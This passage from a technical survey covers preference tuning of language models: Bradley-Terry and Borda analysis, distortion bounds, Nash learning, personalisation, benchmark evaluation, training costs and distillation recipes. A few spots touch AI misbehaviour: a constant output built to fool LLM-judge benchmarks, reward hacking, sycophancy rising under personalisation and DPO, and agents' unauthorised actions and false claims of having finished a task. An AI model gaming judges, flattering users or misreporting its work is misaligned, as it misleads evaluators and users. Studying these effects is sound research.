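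$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

where $z$ is a random response from the pool. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher score always means a higher Borda count.

The result therefore depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and C is a slightly worse rewording of B that everyone ranks just below it. With only A and B in the pool, A scores higher. Adding C leaves A's average win rate at 60%, but B now beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but it requires a reliable measure of similarity.

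The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for each response. Real reward models have to generalise, which can add other errors. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model using a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a single score ranks responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The joke example doesn't meet this condition, because people are divided over the joke but not over the plain answer. No method can always recover average benefit from unlinked comparisons, as the identical labels in that example illustrate. But ignoring intensity can be useful, because it limits the influence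 of a small group with extreme demands.

The researchers tested a partial remedy on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the unsafe response to 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The researchers' alternative predicts a range of scores for each response and uses the low end, which penalises responses that divide raters. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

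### How far average welfare can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss in average utility by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter $k$ sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. At $k=5$, a person prefers a response worth 1 to a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

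With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $k=5$. The proof uses a small minority who value one response at 1 and everything else at 0, and a majority who slightly prefer all the other responses. The right balance makes every comparison a 50:50 split, so the labels are uninformative, although the minority's favourite gives 2.5 times the average utility of any other response.

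Nash learning, described below, achieves this bound. RLHF and DPO have a weaker guarantee without a KL limit. Their distortion grows at least in proportion to $k$ and never exceeds $D(k)^2$, which is about 6.4 at $k=5$. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $k$.

The bounds follow from the assumptions, but the exponential bound requires an unusual dataset, in which most comparisons include a response that the reference model almost never writes. In practice, the compared responses often come from the reference model or one close to it, and Gölz and colleagues leave open the case where they come from the reference model itself. The analysis also covers only one prompt at a time and ignores generalisation error. It gives Nash learning the better guarantee but doesn't show that it will please more people on ordinary prompts.

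### The claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader claim, that no RLHF system can be representative, affordable and robust at once. Their three conditions are:

- **Representativeness:** the learned estimate of a policy's average value to the population is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average.
- **Tractability:** the data and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
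- **Robustness:** under a random disturbance, such as corrupted data or a change in users, the policy's average value stays above a minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$.

They state that the number of operations needed to meet the first and third conditions for a global population grows as $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these definitions. The paper claims to prove the bound but contains no proof, and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches". It defines representativeness only by the average, so a policy that delights 90% of people and harms the rest can satisfy the definition. Checking the average for one policy is also fairly easy. If people can rate a policy from 0 to 1, about 10,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million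 or eight billion. Finding the best policy is harder, but the paper doesn't establish that it must take exponential resources.

The definition of robustness has a similar problem. It involves random disturbances, which a developer can sample, but the argument for intractability relies on finding the worst possible disturbance. The stated bound also gets smaller as the population grows, although the paper argues that larger populations make the problem harder. Representing more people and resisting manipulation both cost money, so developers may well have to trade one against the other, but this is a practical observation and doesn't prove that achieving both is impossible.

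### Policies that no other policy beats

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates how often people would prefer the first. It then looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

In the cycle with groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the solution is a policy that outputs A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against this one. Small changes in the group sizes change these percentages only slightly.

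In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a policy towards this solution by having it compete with a blend of itself and the SFT model. Each generates a response, and the policy's reward is the estimated chance that its response wins, minus one half and a KL penalty. On summarisation, a large language model acting as judge chose the best of twelve versions over an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. But the RLHF policy beat seven of the twelve, and Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either approach is superior. A single AI judge also can't show whether a method better serves people with conflicting preferences.

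Newer self-play methods are simpler. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested the practical form of Direct Nash Optimization, a variant of iterative DPO. In each round, GPT-4o scores five responses from the policy and one of its own, and the policy trains only on pairs with a clear gap in score. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO.

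GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge, and each result comes from a single run. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's own responses was one of several changes that each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points, so imitation of the teacher may explain part of the gain. More fundamentally, the practical method gives each response a single score from 0 to 6. Preferences based on such scores can't form a cycle, so the gain is little evidence that the method handles intransitive preferences. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version loses the theoretical guarantees.

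### Worst-off groups and models that know their user

A Nash policy can choose among responses at random, but it doesn't tailor the choice to each user's preferences. In the three-way cycle with equal groups, each user would get their favourite response only a third of the time.

One alternative is to maximise the benefit to the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF does this by modelling several groups of users and training the policy for whichever group the policy serves worst. In the joke example, it would choose the plain answer, because the joke leaves one group at −10. It would make the same choice if the objectors were 1% of users and lost only 0.1 points each, so a tiny group can veto a benefit to everyone else. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups.

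Another option is to vary a policy's behaviour by group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input and needs only one comparison per user. The groups can overlap, and the method aims to do nearly as well for each group as that group's best fixed policy. On people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the best fixed choice would have given that group 8% more utility than the method did, compared with 28% more than Nash learning did. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing text, and the developer must specify the groups in advance.

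Models can also adapt to individuals. Nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a separate reward model, so many methods learn a few shared components $r_j$ and estimate only a user's weights:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_j w_{u,j}\,r_j(x,y)$$

If the components were brevity and warmth, for instance, a handful of choices might show that one user cares twice as much about brevity.

### Who supplied the preferences

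All these methods except the unmodified Nash approach require information about who made each choice, which most preference datasets leave out. PRISM, released in 2024, links about 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings in about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. It also records their demographics and what they say they want from a chatbot, so researchers can compare people's stated values with their choices.

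Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Its creators varied the values expressed in the responses, because independent samples from one model tend to be too similar to reveal where people disagree. Even so, country and age predict an individual's preferences only roughly, and some apparent disagreement comes from people rating inconsistently.

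Preference data is especially scarce in some languages. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) treat each language as a separate task and search for starting weights that adapt quickly. Their method takes a trial training step on one batch of a language's preference pairs, tests the result on a second batch, and adjusts the starting weights so that such steps work better. It repeats this across languages with plenty of preference data, then trains on the target language as usual.

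With only 100 pairs in the target language, this improved win rates by up to 33.4% over baseline methods, in tests on models with 270 million and 7 billion parameters. But 100 pairs may be too few to correct cultural norms carried over from the other languages, and a higher overall win rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

### One standard or many

The case for personalisation is strongest when a response affects only its reader. Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which half of users value only one response and the other half value only another. Any fixed policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that adapts to the type of user gives 1 and leaves nobody worse off. Choices of length, tone and level of detail often affect only the reader.

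A shared standard makes more sense than a personalised one when other people bear the consequences, as with a request for help in harming someone, or when a question has a correct answer. One policy is also easier to test than millions of variants. People may also share more preferences than the debate suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, other users' choices predicted a person's preferences better than an AI judge with that person's saved memories did.

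The main worry about personalisation is flattery. Suppose that, 45% of the time, users as a whole prefer a response that endorses their mistake to one that doesn't, but one user does so 80% of the time. If the reference model endorses the mistake in 20% of its responses, the best policy at a beta of 1 does so in 17% when trained on everyone's labels and 50% when trained only on this user's. This example shows how personalisation could increase sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. Halpern and colleagues describe the related risk that personalised models narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits on personalisation.

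In the formula for individual rewards, a developer could set one such limit by fixing the weights on accuracy and safety for everyone and letting users change only the weights on style. The components are hard to keep separate, however, because a reward for warmth learned from people's choices may already include a reward for agreeing with them.

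## Measuring whether preference tuning worked

Developers check whether preference tuning worked by comparing the model's responses with another model's, collecting votes from the public, or testing the model on tasks with known answers. They need these checks because the loss can fall or the reward can rise without the responses improving.

### Win rates from an LLM judge

To measure a win rate, a developer has the tuned model and a fixed opponent answer the same prompts, and an LLM judge compares each pair of answers. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the tuned model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The usual benchmarks are:

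| Benchmark | Prompts | Score | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions | Rating out of 10 | Barely separates methods |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Useful for small open models, but the original judge is gone |
| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 500 difficult requests | Win rate against an early GPT-4 | Original judge gone |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 750 difficult or creative requests | Win rate against a newer baseline | Current version, too hard for many small models |

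The three older benchmarks still appear in research, for example in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). MT-Bench has become uninformative for close comparisons. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and ten other methods. Six of the eleven methods scored 6.8 or 6.9 on MT-Bench, while the AlpacaEval scores of those six ranged from 16.6% to 22.7%.

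AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard both used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 26 March 2026 as that model's shutdown date, so new results may not be comparable with published ones. Qu and colleagues tested how much this matters by having GPT-4.1 judge the Llama 3 8B models released by SimPO's inventors. On the original Arena-Hard prompts, the SFT model scored 26.4%, SimPO 20.1% and DPO 16.3%. All eight preference-tuned models scored below the SFT model, although preference tuning had raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Changing the judge and benchmark can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether preference tuning as a whole helped, though the test doesn't show which judge is closer to human preferences.

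*Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes Arena-Hard 2.0 as 500 software engineering and maths problems and 250 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and an optional correction for style. The benchmark suits strong models better than small ones. On its hard prompts, the eight preference-tuned models scored between 0.5% and 7.4%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. AlpacaEval remains useful for small models if one study judges them all the same way. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses several judges, which helps show whether a result depends on the choice of judge.

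### Length-controlled win rates

LLM judges often favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate adjusted for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(a+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}+c\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects this model's results. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

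Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline and $\phi$ is 0.5. On an instruction of average difficulty ($\gamma_x=0$), the formula predicts that the model wins 59% of the time if its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the length term, it predicts 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement was weak (p = 0.07).

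The correction works less well for some models. For an older version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since detailed answers can be more useful. The correction also doesn't adjust for other influences, such as formatting and a confident tone.

### How large the noise is

With $n$ independent verdicts and a win rate of $p$, the 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on either side of the result. For 805 prompts and a win rate of 50%, that is 3.5 percentage points. Narrowing this margin to one point would take about 9,600 prompts. AlpacaEval's interval can be somewhat narrower because its judge gives probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts.

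This interval leaves out variation between training runs, which can be just as large. In Li's controlled study, two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed scored four points apart on a maths test. If win rates across repeated runs of a method have a standard deviation of two points, the uncertainty in one run's win rate grows from 3.5 points to 5.2. Averaging five runs reduces it to about 3.9, but more runs can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

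Comparing two methods combines the uncertainty of both. If their errors are independent, the interval for the difference between two single runs is 7.4 points either way. Testing both models on the same prompts usually narrows this interval, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Researchers should therefore calculate the difference prompt by prompt instead of checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

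### A constant answer that beat real models

A high win rate doesn't guarantee that a model has answered the prompts. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same uninformative output to every prompt. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

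The length correction made the cheating more effective by raising the output's win rate from 76.9%, because the output was short. The researchers designed the output to deceive the judge, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary preference tuning produces such text. But anyone who read a few answers would have noticed the problem, which is a good reason to read samples before trusting a score.

### Votes on public leaderboards

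Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses its visitors' votes instead of an LLM judge. Visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each model a score. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena votes come from people who chose to use the site and to vote, so they may not represent users in general. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.66 between Arena scores and an index of benchmark results across 106 models, so the two measures are clearly related, but neither can replace the other.

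In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version for separate testing.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Because scores depend partly on chance, the highest will usually be too high even if all the variants are equally good.

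To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the two intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because selecting the best score exploits noise. Arena's stronger argument was its estimate that choosing among 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. The two estimates are compatible, because more votes leave less noise to exploit. Arena also said that every developer may test several variants and that finding the best one is a legitimate use of the site.

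The other dispute concerned training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues raised a model's Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that public votes would rise similarly. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in it.

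Arena still allows private testing of several variants. Under its April 2026 policy, a model that was tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 applied a similar label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. New votes remove the effect of luck, but they can't correct for tuning a model to voters' tastes, such as a liking for headings and lists.

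According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also launched a leaderboard for AI agents in June 2026 that uses signals beyond votes, such as file downloads and retries. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. Public votes are still informative about finished models, but a score needs at least 1,000 of them, so the site is impractical for comparing dozens of experimental runs.

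### Accuracy on tasks with known answers

Accuracy tests don't depend on a judge's preferences, and they can show whether preference tuning has damaged other abilities. They become less useful as models improve, because eventually a test can no longer separate them. GSM8K is close to that point even for some small models, since several 7B models in earlier comparisons scored above 80%.

IFBench is a newer test of whether a model follows precise instructions. It has 294 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint that a program can check. It also comes with a separate list of constraints for training, so a model can't do well simply by training on the constraints in the test. But with so few prompts, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of almost six points either way.

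### Testing each training stage

Some open-model developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every training stage. Running the same test on the SFT and DPO checkpoints isolates the effect of the preference stage, as comparing InstructGPT with its SFT model did.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) did this for advice that comforts people without helping them. In one example, a user has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful answer acknowledges the fear and suggests steps such as applying for unemployment benefits that day. A failing answer offers reassurance and little else. To score an answer, a rater ignores the purely supportive sentences and judges whether the rest still helps.

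The researchers wrote 65 scenarios that combine distress with a practical constraint. OLMo 2 7B failed 52.3% of them (34) both before any post-training and after SFT, but 13.8% (9) after DPO, a drop too large to attribute to chance. However, these rates come from two LLM judges, whose scores in the main study agreed only moderately with those of outside human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.49).

The result applies to the whole preference stage, so it can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference data. Failures were also less common in the finished version of Qwen 2.5 than in the pretrained one, and in the later of two releases of a Mistral model, but neither comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning.

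Preference tuning doesn't improve every behaviour. DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. A single overall score can hide both improvements and declines. For instance, GPT-4o ranked among the strongest models on Arena but failed 17% of Ariel and Laban's scenarios with a practical constraint.

### A minimum standard for comparisons

A credible comparison of two preference-tuning methods needs at least the following:

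- **Equal tuning effort.** Raising beta from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 19.2% to 6.6% in Qu and colleagues' tests. Their own method beat well-tuned DPO by only 3.5 points, so a poorly chosen beta could easily create a larger lead than a real improvement. Each method should get a similar number of trial runs, with settings chosen on prompts outside the final test.
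- **Several seeds.** Researchers should train each method at least three times, and preferably five, and report every run. They should also check that changing the seed really changes the order of the training data.
- **A judge unlike the training judge.** The final judge should come from a different model family than the one that labelled the training pairs, so that a higher score doesn't just reflect the labelling model's tastes. Publishing the judge's exact version and all the responses lets others repeat the comparison after the judge shuts down.
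- **Tests outside the training domain.** A method tuned on chat preferences also needs tests of accuracy, safety and sycophancy, with the SFT model included as a baseline. Without that baseline, a comparison can name the best of several methods that all made the model worse.

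## Costs and the training recipes developers use

The cost of preference tuning depends mainly on how many models training has to keep in memory and how much new text it generates, and much less on the choice of loss function.

### Memory for a 7B model

With 16-bit weights and the widely used Adam optimiser, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. A 7B model therefore takes up 112 GB if it is training and 14 GB if it is frozen. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

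| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO with a running reference model | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB |

An NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the option that uses the least memory needs at least two GPUs and PPO needs at least four. Intermediate results take up additional memory, and online methods often keep another 14 GB copy of the policy in separate software for generating text. Training only LoRA's added weights reduces the memory needed for the policy from 112 GB to little more than 14 GB.

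Storing the reference log-probabilities saves 11% of memory here, much less than the half that Lambert suggests. The saving approaches half only if the policy needs little memory beyond its weights.

### Why sampling takes so long

Offline DPO works on text that already exists, so a GPU can process all the tokens of a response in parallel. *Olmo 3* reports a pretraining speed of 7,700 tokens per second per H100 for the 7B model. At that speed, DPO on 100,000 pairs with 1,000 tokens per response would take about 7 GPU-hours, plus 2 or 3 to compute the reference log-probabilities. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $20.

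Generating text is different because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. An H100 can read 60 GB in about 18 milliseconds. Suppose this consists of 14 GB of weights and 46 GB of cache, and each token of text takes up 0.13 MB of cache, as in Llama 3 8B:

| Length of each response | Responses generated at once | Tokens generated per second | Sampling as a share of sampling and update time |
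|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 700 | 39,000 | 16% |
| 30,000 tokens | 23 | 1,300 | 85% |

Sampling therefore takes a modest share of GPU time for short chat replies but the largest share for long reasoning traces. The estimate assumes that the GPU is always full, but a program often has to wait for the slowest response in a batch, which increases sampling's share.

Tasks in which the model uses tools take longer still. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts (complete attempts at a task) from one day of a production run:

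| Task | Median duration | Model turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Most preference data resembles the first row, so preference tuning is usually one of the cheaper kinds of reinforcement learning.

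Judging can also take a lot of compute. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a judge with 235 billion parameters to train a policy with about 30 billion. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and used the judge to compare each one only with the next, so each response appeared once in first position and once in second. With 128 prompts per training step, this reduced the comparisons per step from 15,360 to 2,048.

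### What Olmo 3 cost

The Allen Institute for AI estimates that training Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the recipe on smaller models.

For SFT, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs, which took 36 hours. The DPO trials took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so each run cost at most about $2,300. Reinforcement learning took five days, and the developers later continued the best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. At the same price per GPU-hour, that extension would cost about $226,000, roughly a hundred times the cost of one DPO run.

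An unstable cluster stretched the DPO stage over several days, and stability problems delayed the reinforcement learning stage by at least one day. Evaluation also used a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

### Recipes with a separate preference stage

Olmo 3 keeps Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its developers saw gains at every stage and say that DPO prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Lambert says that SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, also used DPO on reasoning traces after SFT.

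According to Lambert, Liquid AI trained its small LFM2 models with a DPO-style method on partly fresh data before a final RLVR stage. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of losses that divide each response's implicit reward by the length of the response. One version compares the chosen and rejected responses, as DPO does, and another separately raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

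NVIDIA instead used reinforcement learning to train Nemotron 3 Nano on preferences. The main training sequence was SFT, RLVR, RLHF and then RLVR again. NVIDIA trained the RLHF judge on HelpSteer3, public Arena votes and synthetic safety data. During RLHF, responses grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning trace, which wasn't part of the judge's input. NVIDIA added rewards for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and a bonus for the shortest response if its quality score was also high. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. According to Lambert, the Nemotron 3 family also had an offline stage that combines DPO with a binary classification loss, but this stage isn't part of Nano's main sequence.

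NVIDIA has changed how far it separates the stages of training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the RLVR tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in turn. But by April 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had a separate stage for software engineering, because its slow rollouts delayed the other tasks. An RLHF stage followed, to improve instruction following and the general quality of conversations.

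Developers also still use offline preference training for agents. *Bathys* (2026), a November report on models that search the web, describes training with SFT, then KTO, then reinforcement learning. KTO gave a better and more stable model than DPO on data from the same pool. The developers point out that KTO used labels on single attempts while DPO used pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

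### Merging specialists by on-policy distillation

Many developers now train several specialist models and combine them into one. The usual method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, works as follows:

1. The developer trains specialists from a shared starting model, typically with SFT and then reinforcement learning in one domain.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own response to a prompt.
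3. The specialist for that domain reads the response and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. The program updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The loss at each position is a KL divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

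Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The loss is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)\approx0.31$. A version that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with $\ln(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ as its advantage, which here is 0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. Either way, the student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO usually gives one number for the whole response. Because the student learns from its own text, it also gets feedback on mistakes that a fixed set of the teacher's answers might never contain.

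Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 discussion between Lambert and a former colleague, traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. It gives three reasons the method spread. Training one model on maths, code and agent tasks together eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Separate teams can build specialist models in parallel. Researchers had also learned more about making on-policy distillation work.

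DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, was trained with the method at scale. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained the specialists with SFT and GRPO, then replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of their previous recipe with distillation from more than ten teachers.

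DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs few human labels. However, when grading its own responses, the policy may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

Other developers have made preference tuning the job of one or more teachers, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe:

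| Model | Specialist teachers | Teachers for preferences and related behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2 | One, for helpfulness, safety and conversation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 4 | One, trained with RLHF, which supervises 20% of first-round prompts |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Four, for instruction following, human preference, safety and declining to answer |

In these recipes, a reward model affects the final model only through a teacher. Distillation doesn't remove the teacher's biases, so a student trained on a sycophantic teacher would probably be sycophantic too. The loss also favours continuations to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, which could make the student's outputs even less varied.

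### The costs and limits of distillation

Distillation needs no verifier and no text from the teachers, but the teachers take up a lot of memory. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each, so its developers keep one at a time on the accelerators and the others in ordinary memory. DeepSeek loads teachers from shared storage when it needs them. A full set of probabilities has about 128,000 numbers per token, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities from it. In the larger model, that state has only 7,168 numbers per token.

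Developers disagree about whether the full set is worth this effort. DeepSeek found that using only the sampled token made updates noisy and often unstable. But *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the sampled tokens' probabilities. NVIDIA also used one score per sampled token for Nemotron 3.5 Super. In the second round, it capped the penalty at about 0.22 for a token to which the teacher gives a very low probability, compared with 1.39 for the second token in the example above.

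Distillation also works less well when teachers differ too much from the student. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes repeated rounds of distillation, NVIDIA found that teachers from substantially different training pipelines don't combine well, a finding Lambert and Timbers discuss. NVIDIA hypothesises that the student writes text unlike anything the teacher has learned to handle, which makes the teacher's feedback less reliable. The student also often scored lower than its teachers.

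Distillation can also damage skills that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that the Nemotron 3 Ultra recipe protects these skills by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher. The Nemotron 3.5 Super recipe reserves 5% of first-round prompts for the same purpose.

On-policy distillation may not be necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data worked equally well, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that training on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists stay close to the student, but that weight merging is less reliable for large language models. Some developers have used other methods. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on the outputs of three specialists before a final round of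 reinforcement learning, and the Chinese model GLM-5 went through separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use.

### Is DPO only good enough for a solid model?

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he is partly judging his own recipes. His main argument is that DPO works well in recipes like Olmo 3's, where the SFT data comes from many other models and leaves the student model with inconsistent behaviour that DPO can smooth out. A laboratory that generates cleaner data with its own models has less to gain. Most large laboratories can also afford online methods, which he expects to reach higher peak performance because a fixed dataset covers only some of the responses a model might write.

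In the *Interconnects* discussion, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes around the time of DeepSeek's R1, as developers moved preferences into the rewards for reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed much better than offline DPO, which supports Lambert's point about peak performance. But online DPO roughly matched GRPO in their experiments, so the limitation seems to come from the fixed data, not the DPO loss.

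The recipes are weaker evidence, because developers also copy each other and work within organisational limits. Timbers points out that Nemotron 3 Super gained a lot from a traditional RLHF stage after such stages had fallen out of fashion. He suspects that developers base some changes on fashion more than on careful tests. Lambert says that Olmo 3's recipe stayed simple partly because the institute couldn't coordinate a more complicated one. A fair test would be to train the same large model with and without a DPO stage, then compare the two after reinforcement learning.

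Lambert still expects DPO to work for many teams that are building a first recipe and want the most improvement for their compute. His judgement is about the best achievable model, which most developers aren't trying to build.

### What closed laboratories disclose

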